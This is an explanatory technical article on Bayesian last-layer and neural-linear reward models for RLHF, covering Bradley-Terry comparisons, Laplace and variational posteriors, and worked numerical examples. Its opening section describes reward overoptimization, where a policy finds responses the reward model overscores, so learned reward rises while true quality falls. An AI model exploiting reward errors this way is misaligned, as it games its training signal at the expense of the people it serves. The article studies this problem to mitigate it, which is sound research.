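# Bayesian last layers and neural-linear reward models for language-model feedback

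## Reward models and the case for uncertainty in their final layer

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and estimates, as a single number, how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which a language model that already writes fluent text learns which answers people prefer. Most reward models are language models whose last component has been replaced with a linear layer. The network turns the text into a vector, and the linear layer turns the vector into a score. A Bayesian last layer keeps the rest of the network unchanged but replaces the linear layer's fixed weights with a probability distribution, so every score comes with an error bar.

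### From comparisons to a score

The training data are mostly comparisons, because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source because political positions change. The user prefers the longer answer. The record of that choice contains the prompt x, the preferred response y and the rejected response y', but not how much better the preferred response was.

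The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 article on paired comparisons, connects such choices to scores. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x,y) and that the probability of a choice depends only on the gap between two rewards:

P(y beats y' | x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A reward gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')) over the dataset. This formula depends only on the gaps, so adding 10 to the reward of every response would leave all the predicted choices unchanged. A reward of 4.2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another reward.

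Developers usually build the network by taking a pretrained language model, removing the layer that predicts the next word, and attaching a reward head with a single output. The head receives the embedding z(x,y), typically the network's internal state at the last token of the response, and computes a weighted sum of its coordinates, r(x,y) = θᵀz(x,y). Everything below the head is the feature map. Liu and colleagues list embedding widths of 768 coordinates for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, and 12,288 for GPT-3. In a reward model built on LLaMA 7B, the head therefore holds about one in every 1.7 million weights. Because the head is linear, the reward gap equals θᵀδ, where δ = z(x,y) − z(x,y') is the embedding difference. With the embeddings held fixed, fitting θ to the comparisons is ordinary logistic regression with δ as the input.

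A trained reward model can steer a language model through reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the weights of the language model, or "policy", so that its responses earn higher rewards. Training usually also penalizes the policy in proportion to its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy, a measure of how far its distribution over responses has moved. Best-of-n selection leaves the weights unchanged. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the user sees the one the reward model scores highest.

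Both procedures search for responses with high scores, and some responses score highly by mistake. When the search finds these, the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls, which is called reward overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then declined. Adding a KL penalty to their reinforcement learning did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given divergence.

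How much optimization a reward model can withstand depends on how many comparisons it was trained on. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved that in an idealized setting the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted divergence. They then trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and ran best-of-n selection with n up to 8,192. For their smallest model and noiseless labels, a √log M curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. √log M grows by a factor of only 1.4 as M rises from 600 to 300,000. A log M curve explained 99.0% of the variation, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than its slowness.

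Buying labels in bulk therefore brings diminishing returns early. But the theorem covers only pairs chosen without any knowledge of the rewards. It doesn't establish how much more a developer could gain from the same labelling budget by knowing where the reward model lacks data. Directing labelling to those areas is one of two practical reasons for wanting an uncertainty estimate. The other is pessimism, which means lowering high scores that rest on little evidence before the policy learns to exploit them.

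### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes the usual distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself, while epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge. Further data can reduce only the epistemic kind.

As an example of aleatoric uncertainty, suppose a prompt asks for a birthday message to a boss, and the two responses are a warm paragraph and a crisp pair of lines. If half of all annotators prefer each response, a thousand more labels would only confirm the even split. Such cases are common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that most disagreement in human-labelled preference data comes from sources such as underspecified tasks and response style, and they argue against treating it as simple noise. The Bradley-Terry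 model does treat it as noise, and allows for a large amount. When Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities of their gold model, 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones.

As an example of epistemic uncertainty, suppose the two responses are mathematical proofs in Icelandic, one with a fatal gap, and the reward model was trained on English small talk. Competent readers would agree almost unanimously on which proof is better. The reward model might well learn to identify the better proof from a few hundred similar comparisons, but until it is trained on them, its reward gap for this pair is close to arbitrary.

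An ordinary reward model may return a gap of 0, and so a probability of 50%, for both pairs. A distribution over θ separates them. Write Y for the label (1 if y wins, 0 if it loses) and p_θ for the probability of a win under head weights θ. Then

Var(Y) = Var_θ(p_θ) + E_θ[p_θ(1 − p_θ)],

where the variance and the average on the right run over all the weight vectors that remain plausible given the data. The first term is epistemic and the second aleatoric. If every plausible θ gives the birthday pair a probability of 0.5, the epistemic term is 0 and the aleatoric term is 0.25. If half of the plausible weight vectors give the proofs 0.95 and the other half 0.05, the average is again 0.5 and the total again 0.25, but now 0.2025 of it is epistemic. With a single θ the epistemic term is zero by construction, whatever the data.

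An arbitrary gap can also be far from 0. The fitted weights might happen to favor the flawed proof by 3, and the resulting 95% probability would look the same as one based on thousands of relevant comparisons. This case matters most for overoptimization because a search for high scores will find errors that make scores too high.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty methods for reward models, notes that any uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic under the standard Bradley-Terry model, because that model places all of the randomness in the label and none in the reward. This doesn't hold for reward models that also add noise to the reward, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman stress that the division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is never absolute. In the birthday example, a system that also knew each annotator's taste could predict part of what seems random.

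*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that some epistemic uncertainty remains however much data is collected from the same source, and that only data from elsewhere can reduce it. For example, suppose the more accurate answer is also the longer one in every pair in a preference dataset used for training. Another million such pairs would not show whether annotators reward accuracy or length, but a handful in which the more accurate answer is shorter would.

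### Inference over the last layer only

A fully Bayesian reward model would have a distribution over every weight in the network. For 7 billion weights, even a Gaussian needs a covariance matrix with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. The common substitute is an ensemble of several reward models whose disagreement serves as the uncertainty estimate, but the developer has to train them all and query each one for every response.

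A Bayesian last layer strikes a different bargain: exact or nearly exact inference over the few thousand weights of the head, and no inference at all over the billions below. With 4,096 weights the covariance matrix has some 17 million entries. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, put the price of a reward with its variance at one forward pass plus a matrix-vector product of order d², where d is the width of the embedding. For d = 4,096 that product is tiny next to the forward pass. (The formulas come in the next section.)

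The head is chosen partly for convenience, but Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) also defend the choice in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. They argue that pretraining on enormous amounts of text makes the embedding useful for many tasks, whereas the head's weights depend strictly on the preference data, so the reliability of a reward depends on the head. They cite experiments in which retraining only the last layer of a network, on a small dataset free of a misleading correlation, made the network much more robust to that correlation.

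This argument is reasonable when the pretrained network is frozen. It is weaker for the standard recipe, which trains the whole network on the comparisons, because the embedding then depends on the same limited data as the head. A distribution over θ also does not account for flaws in the features. If the network maps a good response and a bad one to the same embedding, both get the same reward and the same error bar, however wide the distribution is.

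### From Bayesian optimization to reward models

The technique is older than reward models for language. Snoek, Rippel and colleagues used it in *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks* (2015) to speed up Bayesian optimization, which searches for the best inputs to a function that is slow to evaluate. The inputs might be the learning rate and layer sizes of a network that is slow to train. The usual tool, a Gaussian process, takes time that grows with the cube of the number of trials. They trained an ordinary network to predict the result of a trial, then replaced its output layer with Bayesian linear regression. This made the running time linear in the number of trials and cubic only in the width of the last hidden layer, which was about 50. They acknowledge that others had tried inference over the last layer alone as early as 2008.

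Their error bars depended heavily on the network's features. With the common ReLU activation function they could be extremely wide, while the bounded tanh function gave realistic ones. Some settings were invalid, so the group also predicted whether a setting would be valid, using logistic regression on the network's features with a Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centered on the most probable weights. This side component is arguably a closer precursor of a Bayesian reward head than the article's main model, because a preference label is also a yes-or-no outcome.

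Researchers came to call the combination a neural-linear model. Ober and Rasmussen (2019), in *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, describe it as a compromise between tractability and expressiveness and list uses in active learning and reinforcement learning. In bandit problems, where a program chooses repeatedly among actions with unknown payoffs, the model must be paired with a rule that uses its uncertainty to choose actions.

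*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) and its successor by Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, extended Bayesian last layers to rewards learned from comparisons. Their method learns a reward for Atari games from ranked demonstrations. It pretrains a feature map on auxiliary tasks, freezes it, and then samples head weights by Markov chain Monte Carlo. Each step proposes a small random change to the weights and accepts or rejects it by comparing the Bradley-Terry likelihood before and after. Because the reward is linear in the features, the program can add up the features of each demonstration once and reuse the sums for every proposal. Drawing 100,000 samples took five minutes on a laptop. Brown and colleagues used the samples to bound how badly a policy might perform under the true reward, and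 to detect policies that exploit errors in the learned reward.

By 2024, Zhang, Ton and colleagues had applied the approach to language models by adding last-layer uncertainty to reward models that were already trained. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) extended the uncertainty below the last layer by applying the Laplace approximation to LoRA weights, which are small trainable corrections to the network's weight matrices.

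### Where the features come from

Bayesian heads with identical mathematics can behave quite differently on different features, and studies of reward models differ in the features they use more than their shared terminology suggests.

Some methods use generic frozen features from a language model not trained as a reward model. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) attaches a head of about 512 weights to a frozen language model and applies the Laplace approximation to the head alone. The comparisons affect only the head's weights θ, so the distribution over θ accounts for all of them. But the features may not capture what annotators care about, and no choice of θ can make up for that.

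Others take features from a reward model whose entire network has already been fitted to comparisons. They freeze the network and compute a distribution for the head, much as Snoek and colleagues did with their regression network. *RewardUQ* compares generic features from the Qwen3 language models with features from the Skywork reward models, which are Qwen3 models fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. When a head is fitted on Skywork features to the roughly 62,000 comparisons in the UltraFeedback dataset, its distribution accounts only for those comparisons. The 26 million pairs affect it only through the embeddings, which the calculation treats as fixed.

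In the remaining setting, training fine-tunes the features together with the head, so the features keep changing. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind do this in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. After each batch of 64 comparisons, they update the network along with one ordinary head, then hold the network fixed while they update 100 further heads, whose disagreement measures the uncertainty. Those heads are small nonlinear networks, so the method is not a Bayesian last layer, but it similarly confines the uncertainty to the top of the network. With a Gaussian over θ, the covariance would summarize embedding differences from a feature map that the next update will change, so the developer would have to either recompute the embeddings of all past comparisons or use an outdated summary.

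## How the posterior over the reward head is computed

Once the feature map is fixed, a Bayesian reward head has only a few hundred to a few thousand unknown weights. By Bayes' rule, the posterior (the distribution over those weights after training) is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of the observed labels given the weights. The posterior has an exact formula when the labels are numerical ratings with Gaussian noise. But preference data are mostly comparisons, which don't give a usable formula, so reward models need an approximation.

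### Ratings: the exact case

Suppose annotators rated each response with a number instead of choosing between two. Write qᵢ for the rating of response i and zᵢ for its embedding, and assume that

qᵢ = θᵀzᵢ + noise,

where the noise is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s². Before any ratings arrive, the weights have the prior N(0, λ⁻¹I), meaning that each weight is independently Gaussian around 0 with variance 1/λ. The number λ is the prior precision (a precision is the inverse of a variance), and a large λ keeps the weights close to 0. Up to a constant, the log of the posterior is

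−(1/2s²) Σ(qᵢ − θᵀzᵢ)² − (λ/2)‖θ‖².

Both terms are quadratic in θ, and a distribution whose logarithm is quadratic is a Gaussian. Completing the square gives its precision matrix A and its mean m:

A = λI + (1/s²) Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ, m = A⁻¹ (1/s²) Σ qᵢzᵢ.

Each rating adds zᵢzᵢᵀ/s² to the precision. The posterior therefore narrows along the directions of the rated embeddings and keeps the width of the prior everywhere else. With a single feature and λ = s² = 1, four ratings that average 2 for responses with z = 1 give a precision of 5, a mean of 8/5 = 1.6 and a standard deviation of 1/√5, about 0.45.

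The reward of a new response with embedding z is then Gaussian, with mean mᵀz and variance zᵀA⁻¹z. A rating of that response has variance zᵀA⁻¹z + s², where the first term is epistemic and the second aleatoric. The ratings themselves do not appear in A, so a developer can calculate how much a new rating would narrow the posterior before paying for it.

### What changes with comparisons

A Gaussian prior multiplied by a Gaussian likelihood is another Gaussian, a convenience that statisticians call conjugacy. Comparisons destroy it. Let Yᵢ be 1 if the first response of pair i wins and 0 if it loses. Under the Bradley-Terry model the posterior is proportional to

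exp(−(λ/2)‖θ‖²) × Π σ(θᵀδᵢ)^Yᵢ (1 − σ(θᵀδᵢ))^(1−Yᵢ).

With one feature, a single win with δ = 1 multiplies the prior's bell curve by an S-shaped curve. The result is lopsided because the S-shaped curve nearly eliminates the density at large negative weights and leaves the density at large positive weights almost unchanged. Each further comparison multiplies in another S-shaped curve, and the product never belongs to a standard family of distributions. Rescaling it to integrate to 1 would require an integral over all the weights at once, for which no formula exists.

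The posterior has exactly one peak because −log σ(t) is convex and the prior adds a strictly convex penalty. Approximating the posterior with a Gaussian centered at that peak is therefore much safer than doing the same for a whole neural network, whose loss can have many separate minima.

### The Laplace approximation

To compute the Laplace approximation, one fits the model as usual and then calculates the curvature of the loss once. In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) trace the method to the 18th century and argue that deep learning researchers have neglected it for poor reasons.

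The fit finds the most probable weights, θ̂. At the peak of the posterior the gradient is zero, which gives the condition that *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) derives:

Σ (Yᵢ − σ(θ̂ᵀδᵢ)) δᵢ − λθ̂ = 0.

Each label adds a term to the gradient, equal to δᵢ times the difference between the label and its predicted probability. At θ̂, the sum of these terms exactly balances the gradient from the prior, which points toward 0. The equation for θ̂ has no closed-form solution because θ̂ appears inside σ. Newton's method finds θ̂ in a few steps, each of which moves the weights by the current gradient multiplied by the inverse curvature.

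The curvature calculation replaces the negative log posterior with its second-order Taylor expansion around θ̂. The first-order term vanishes because the gradient there is zero, which leaves a quadratic and hence a Gaussian. Its precision is the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian):

H = λI + Σ wᵢδᵢδᵢᵀ, with wᵢ = σ'(θ̂ᵀδᵢ) = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the predicted probability that the first response wins. The approximate posterior is N(θ̂, H⁻¹). For the network as a whole, *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) writes the distribution as this Gaussian times a point mass on all the other weights.

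H has the same form as A, with wᵢ in place of 1/s², so one comparison narrows the posterior as much as a direct measurement of the reward gap with noise variance 1/wᵢ. That variance is 4 for an evenly matched pair, where wᵢ is 0.25, and about 22 for a pair with a predicted gap of 3, where wᵢ is 0.045. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare such lopsided pairs to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which would teach us little about either player.

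*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* notes that the Hessian of a whole network might not be positive definite. If it isn't, it does not define a Gaussian. The head's Hessian is always positive definite, because it is the sum of λI, which is positive definite, and terms that are positive semidefinite.

The derivation assumes that training has reached θ̂. *RewardUQ* trains its Bayesian heads for a single epoch with AdamW, so training may stop somewhat short of the peak. In that case, the first-order term is not exactly zero, and the Gaussian is slightly off center.

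### A worked example

Take two features, λ = 1, and twelve comparisons that all have δ = (1, 0). The first response wins nine of them.

The second coordinate of every δ is zero, so the condition for θ̂₂ reduces to −λθ̂₂ = 0 and the second weight stays at 0. The condition for the first weight is

9 − 12σ(θ̂₁) − θ̂₁ = 0.

If Newton's method starts from a weight of 0, every predicted probability is 0.5, the gradient is 9 − 6 = 3, and the curvature is 1 + 12 × 0.25 = 4, so the first step goes to 0.75. The next step goes to 0.778, and later steps don't change the first three decimals. As a check, σ(0.778) = 0.685 predicts 8.22 wins out of twelve, and the difference from the observed wins, 9 − 8.22 = 0.78, matches the weight. Without the prior, the weight would be log(9/3) = 1.10, which reproduces the observed win rate of 75%, so the prior lowers the predicted win rate from 75% to 68.5%.

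Each comparison has the weight w = 0.685 × 0.315 = 0.216. The curvature along the first feature is 1 + 12 × 0.216 = 3.59, and H is diagonal with entries 3.59 and 1. The first weight therefore has a posterior mean of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 1/√3.59 = 0.53, while the second has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as in the prior. Twelve thousand more comparisons with the same δ would reduce the first weight's standard deviation to about 0.02 and leave the second weight's distribution unchanged.

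### From weights to rewards and probabilities

A reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates of θ, and any weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is Gaussian. The reward of a single response is therefore Gaussian, with mean θ̂ᵀz and variance zᵀH⁻¹z. The margin between two responses is also Gaussian, with mean θ̂ᵀδ and variance δᵀH⁻¹δ.

The probability that one response beats the other takes one more approximation. It is the average of σ(t) over a Gaussian margin t with mean μ and variance v, and that average has no closed form. But if the Gaussian cumulative distribution function Φ took the place of σ, the average would have one. The two curves are similar enough for the swap: Φ(t√(π/8)) has the same slope as σ(t) at t = 0. Swapping, averaging and swapping back gives

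P(y beats y') ≈ σ(μ / √(1 + πv/8)).

*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which is about matching users to language models, uses Φ instead of σ as the choice model. This makes the step exact, although its input, the Gaussian posterior, still comes from a Laplace approximation.

In the worked example, new pairs with embedding differences (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 3) all have an expected margin of 0.78, so an ordinary reward head would give each a probability of 69%. Their margins have standard deviations of 0.53, 1.13 and 3.05, and the corrected probabilities are 68%, 65% and 59%. The correction moves probabilities toward 50% but never across it, so it changes how pairs rank by confidence without changing which response in a pair is more likely to be preferred.

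"Closed form" therefore covers less for comparisons than for ratings:

| Quantity | Ratings with Gaussian noise | Bradley-Terry comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable weights | Exact, from one linear system | Iterative solution |
| Covariance of the weights | Exact | Formula for the approximating Gaussian |
| Mean and variance of a reward or margin | Exact | Exact for the approximating Gaussian |
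| Distribution of the next label | Exact | Probit-style formula, or numerical integration |
| Evidence for choosing λ | Exact | Laplace formula |

Daxberger and colleagues point out that a Gaussian over the last layer's weights gives a Gaussian output without any approximation, because the output is linear in those weights. With a Gaussian over the weights of a whole network, the output is Gaussian only if one first replaces the network with a linear approximation. Because the margin is a single number, a developer who distrusts the probit-style formula can instead integrate σ over the margin's distribution on a grid of a few dozen points.

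### How good the Gaussian is

Because the data inform only one weight in the worked example, the exact posterior is easy to integrate numerically. It has a mean of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 0.54, while the Laplace approximation gives 0.78 and 0.53. The exact posterior is skewed to the right, which a Gaussian cannot reproduce. For a pair with δ = (1, 0), the exact probability of a win is 68.2%. The uncorrected estimate of 68.5% happens to be slightly closer than the corrected 67.7%, because the correction starts from the posterior's peak instead of its mean. For narrow margins, the choice between the two estimates hardly matters.

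The Laplace approximation needs more data in high dimensions. *Tight Bounds on the Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions* (Katsevich, 2023) measures its error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. With d weights and n observations, the error grows like d/√n, so a good approximation needs n to be much larger than d². Earlier work had mostly required n to be much larger than d³. Katsevich also used logistic regression to show that the d² requirement cannot in general be relaxed.

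A head on 4,096 features would need far more than 17 million comparisons to meet this condition, and even a head with 512 weights would need far more than 262,000. UltraFeedback has about 62,000. Taken at face value, the theory gives no assurance for the heads people actually fit.

Two considerations make this less alarming. First, *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions* (2023) notes that the approximation improves as a Gaussian prior gets stronger. In directions about which the comparisons give no information, the posterior is the prior, which is already Gaussian. With 600 comparisons and 4,096 features, there are at least 3,496 such directions. Second, total variation distance is a strict measure because it compares the whole joint distribution of thousands of weights. A reward model requires only the distribution of one margin at a time, which can be accurate even when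 the joint distribution is not. This accuracy is possible but not guaranteed, which is one motive for the variational methods in the next section, which fit the Gaussian by a different criterion.

### Storage, queries and updates

Stored in 32-bit numbers, the inverse of H takes about 1 megabyte for a head of 512 weights, 67 megabytes for 4,096 features, and about 600 megabytes for the 12,288 features of GPT-3. All of these are small compared with the network, since a model with 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

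Running such a model over one token takes roughly 7 billion multiplications, about one per weight, which makes a handy unit:

- For d = 4,096, a variance zᵀH⁻¹z costs about 1/400 as much as one token.
- Building H from 62,000 comparisons takes nd² multiplications, about as much as running the model over 150 tokens.
- Inverting H takes on the order of d³ multiplications, or about ten tokens' worth.

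The embeddings take the most compute, because the network must process two full responses for each comparison. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that the embedding differences be computed once and kept in memory. For UltraFeedback and 4,096 features, the stored differences take up about one gigabyte.

When a new comparison arrives, H gains a single term wδδᵀ. The Sherman-Morrison formula then updates the inverse without inverting anything:

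(H + wδδᵀ)⁻¹ = H⁻¹ − w(H⁻¹δ)(H⁻¹δ)ᵀ / (1 + wδᵀH⁻¹δ).

This update takes on the order of d² operations. If H is the identity matrix, δ = (1, 0) and w = 0.25, the variance of the first weight falls from 1 to 1 − 0.25/1.25 = 0.8, which matches the value calculated directly, 1/1.25.

The update is exact for ratings but only approximate for comparisons, because each new label also moves θ̂, and every old weight wᵢ depends on θ̂. An exact update would have to revisit the whole dataset.

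### Weighted and unweighted curvature

Some methods avoid that computation by dropping the weights. Das and colleagues analyze a version of their algorithm that uses the weighted H, but their practical version replaces H with V = λI + Σδᵢδᵢᵀ, which takes less computation to update. *RewardUQ* does the same, citing them. Shen and colleagues observe that the unweighted sum comes from linear regression with Gaussian noise. Using it amounts to treating each comparison as a measurement of the reward gap with noise variance 1, when the true variance is at least 4.

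In the worked example, V has the entry 1 + 12 = 13 for the first feature, so the standard deviation is 1/√13 = 0.28 instead of 0.53. The untouched feature keeps its standard deviation of 1. Dropping the weights therefore shrinks the error bars unevenly. It makes the model overconfident only where it has data, by a factor of at least 2 where data are plentiful.

The factor also differs between directions that have equal amounts of data. Suppose a developer has twelve comparisons of evenly matched pairs along one feature, and twelve along another where the predicted gap is 3. With λ = 1, the weighted standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.81. Without the weighting, both are 0.28, which misses the greater uncertainty about the second feature.

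How much this matters depends on what the uncertainty is used for. When it only ranks candidate pairs for labelling, the overall scale is irrelevant and only the distortion between directions does harm. Das and colleagues say that their theoretical guarantee still holds after the swap, but it contains a constant, κ, equal to the largest possible value of 1/wᵢ. This constant is 22 for gaps of up to 3 and 150 for gaps of up to 5. When the uncertainty is used as a penalty on the reward, the scale matters, and a developer has to restore it with a multiplier.

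One compromise that takes less computation is to give every comparison a constant weight of 0.25. This allows the same incremental updates as V and is correct for evenly matched pairs, but it is still overconfident for lopsided ones.

The other comes from *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025), which computes each weight only once, just after its label arrives. Early weights are then somewhat out of date, but the matrix reflects how lopsided each pair seemed at the time. The paper also replaces the iterative search for θ̂ with a single step per label. Total time is proportional to the number of labels T, whereas refitting the head from scratch after every label takes time of order T² log T.

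In an experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 6,400 actively chosen comparisons, this approach took 1,489 seconds and conventional refitting took 4,982. The experiment used an iterative method to approximate products between vectors and the matrix for the 4,096 features, without storing the matrix.

### Well-known margins between poorly known scores

For the same pair of responses, the variance of a score, zᵀH⁻¹z, can be very different from the variance of the margin, δᵀH⁻¹δ. Suppose the second feature of the worked example records something about the prompt, such as whether it concerns cooking, so both responses share its value. Let their embeddings be z = (1, 3) and z' = (0, 3).

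The margin has a standard deviation of 0.53. But the first response's score has a variance of 0.28 + 9 × 1 = 9.28 and a standard deviation of 3.05, and the second's has a standard deviation of 3. Nearly all of that uncertainty is about how good answers to cooking questions are in general, which can't be learned by comparing two answers to the same cooking question. If a developer subtracted one standard deviation from each score as a precaution, both responses would lose about 3 points, mostly because of uncertainty that doesn't affect the choice between them.

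A constant term in the reward is an extreme case. It cancels in every δ, so its posterior always equals its prior. Shen and colleagues leave it out for this reason. They also allow comparisons between responses to different prompts, which would carry information about features like the cooking feature.

Ensembles have a similar problem, since their members can produce the same margins but rewards that differ by a constant. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that pulls the rewards of its ensemble members toward zero, and warns that omitting it can inflate the standard deviations.

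Das and colleagues and Li and colleagues both require the coordinates of θ to sum to zero so that the data can determine θ, but this constraint is not always enough. It works in the classical Bradley-Terry model, where each item has its own parameter and adding the same constant to all of them changes no gap. With general embeddings, the data leave θ undetermined in the directions orthogonal to every observed δ, and the constraint may not remove any of them.

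Measuring rewards against a reference works better. Li and colleagues subtract a baseline vector from the features before computing their uncertainty penalty. Zhang and colleagues subtract the rewards of reference responses, such as annotators' good answers, in their training objective. If the reference is another response to the same prompt, the features that the two responses share cancel.

Zhang and colleagues' uncertainty estimate, however, departs from the posterior in another way. They compute √(zᵀM⁻¹z), where M sums zzᵀ over every response in the dataset instead of δδᵀ over every pair. A feature with the same value in both responses is then treated as well observed, even though comparing them gives no information about its weight. If all twelve pairs in the example have the embeddings (1, 3) and (0, 3), then M has the rows (13, 36) and (36, 217), and the uncertainty is 0.38 for the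 first weight and 0.09 for the second.

The ratio of these numbers matters more than their overall scale, because the method multiplies them by a further constant. M makes the second weight about four times as certain as the first, although the labels determine the first weight moderately well and the second not at all. A response that differed from its rivals in the second feature would therefore wrongly look safe. The estimate may still help detect unfamiliar text, since unusual embeddings get large values, but the labels can leave the reward uncertain even for familiar text.

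### Adding two separate intervals

Many applications give each response its own interval and then ask whether two intervals overlap. The variance of a margin, however, is

Var(r − r') = Var(r) + Var(r') − 2Cov(r, r'), where Cov(r, r') = zᵀH⁻¹z'.

*CUPID in the Model Zoo* keeps the covariance term in its formula for the probability of a preference, but *RewardUQ* does not. *RewardUQ* calculates the largest plausible margin as the upper bound on the first response's reward minus the lower bound on the second's, and the smallest as the first's lower bound minus the second's upper bound. The width of the resulting interval is proportional to the sum of the two standard deviations.

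The sum of the two responses' standard deviations is never smaller than the true standard deviation of the margin, and it can be much larger. For the two cooking responses the covariance is 9, so the margin's variance is 9.28 + 9 − 18 = 0.28, as before, and its standard deviation is 0.53. Adding the separate standard deviations gives 6.05. Adding the variances as if the errors were independent gives a standard deviation of 4.28, which is also too large.

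RewardUQ counts a prediction as confident when the two responses' intervals do not overlap. For its Bayesian head, each interval extends half a standard deviation in each direction. Under this rule, the gap of 0.78 would have to exceed 3.03 for the prediction to count as confident. If the rule instead used half the standard deviation of the margin itself, the gap would only have to exceed 0.26, and the prediction would count as confident.

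A benchmark of many methods has a practical reason to use separate intervals, since every method can supply a score and an error bar for each response. For a Bayesian linear head, this discards information that takes almost no extra computation to keep. Dropping the weights makes the intervals too narrow, while treating them separately has the opposite effect. These errors have different causes and will not generally cancel.

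### What the prior strength means

The same λ can describe two very different priors, depending on whether the training loss is a sum over comparisons or a mean. With a sum, minimizing

Σ lossᵢ + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

gives the most probable weights under a prior with precision λ. With a mean, minimizing

(1/n) Σ lossᵢ + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

has the same solution as minimizing Σ lossᵢ + (nλ/2)‖θ‖², so the prior precision is actually nλ.

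*RewardUQ* combines the two conventions by defining its fitted weights with the mean loss but its Hessian as a sum over the n comparisons plus λI. As written, the center of the posterior comes from a prior with precision nλ and the covariance from one with precision λ. Its hyperparameter search tried λ = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. With 62,000 comparisons and λ = 0.01, the prior standard deviation per weight is 0.04 for the fitted weights and 10 for the covariance.

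In the worked example, a mean loss with λ = 1 makes the real prior precision 12. With this prior, the most probable value of the first weight falls from 0.78 to 0.20, and the standard deviations are 0.26 for the first weight and 0.29 for the second. Adding only λI to the Hessian would give standard deviations of 0.50 and 1.

RewardUQ's intervals can still be useful despite this, because the benchmark picks λ by performance on held-out data. But the reported uncertainty is no longer the posterior standard deviation of any single model. Using nλI in the Hessian would fix this, as would dividing the penalty in the mean loss by n. Dividing the penalty is better when labels keep arriving, because with a mean loss and a constant λ, the implied prior tightens as fast as the data accumulate, and the fitted weights stay too small however many comparisons there are.

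The scale of the embeddings matters as well. Doubling every embedding has the same effect on the rewards as dividing λ by four, so a value of λ that suits one language model may be quite wrong for another. Daxberger and colleagues recommend choosing it by the evidence, the probability that the model as a whole assigns to the observed labels. The Laplace approximation gives its logarithm as

log P(labels | θ̂) − (λ/2)‖θ̂‖² + (d/2) log λ − ½ log det H.

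The developer computes the approximate marginal likelihood for several values of λ and keeps the λ that gives the highest result, which requires no held-out data. The comparison is meaningful only if the fit and the Hessian use the same prior.

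## Variational heads: fitting the distribution during training

A Laplace posterior goes out of date whenever training changes the feature map. A variational last layer avoids this by training the mean and covariance of the head's weights by gradient descent, together with the rest of the network. *Variational Bayesian Last Layers* (Harrison, Willes and Snoek, 2024) derives such a head for regression and classification, and extending it to comparisons takes a short derivation. Two reward models from 2026 also use variational training, but they put some or all of the randomness outside the head, so their error bars mean something different.

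### A lower bound that needs no sampling

Let q(θ) = N(μ, S) be the Gaussian we want to fit. Training chooses μ and S to maximize a lower bound on the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, or evidence:

log P(labels) ≥ E_q[log P(labels | θ)] − KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term on the right is high when weights drawn from q give the labels high probability. The second is the KL divergence of q from the prior. The gap between the two sides equals the KL divergence of q from the true posterior, so with the features fixed, raising the bound reduces that divergence.

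Many variational methods estimate the first term by drawing random weights at every training step, which makes the gradients noisy. For ratings with noise variance s², Harrison and colleagues use an exact formula instead. Up to a constant, each rating contributes

−(1/2s²) [(ratingᵢ − μᵀzᵢ)² + zᵢᵀSzᵢ].

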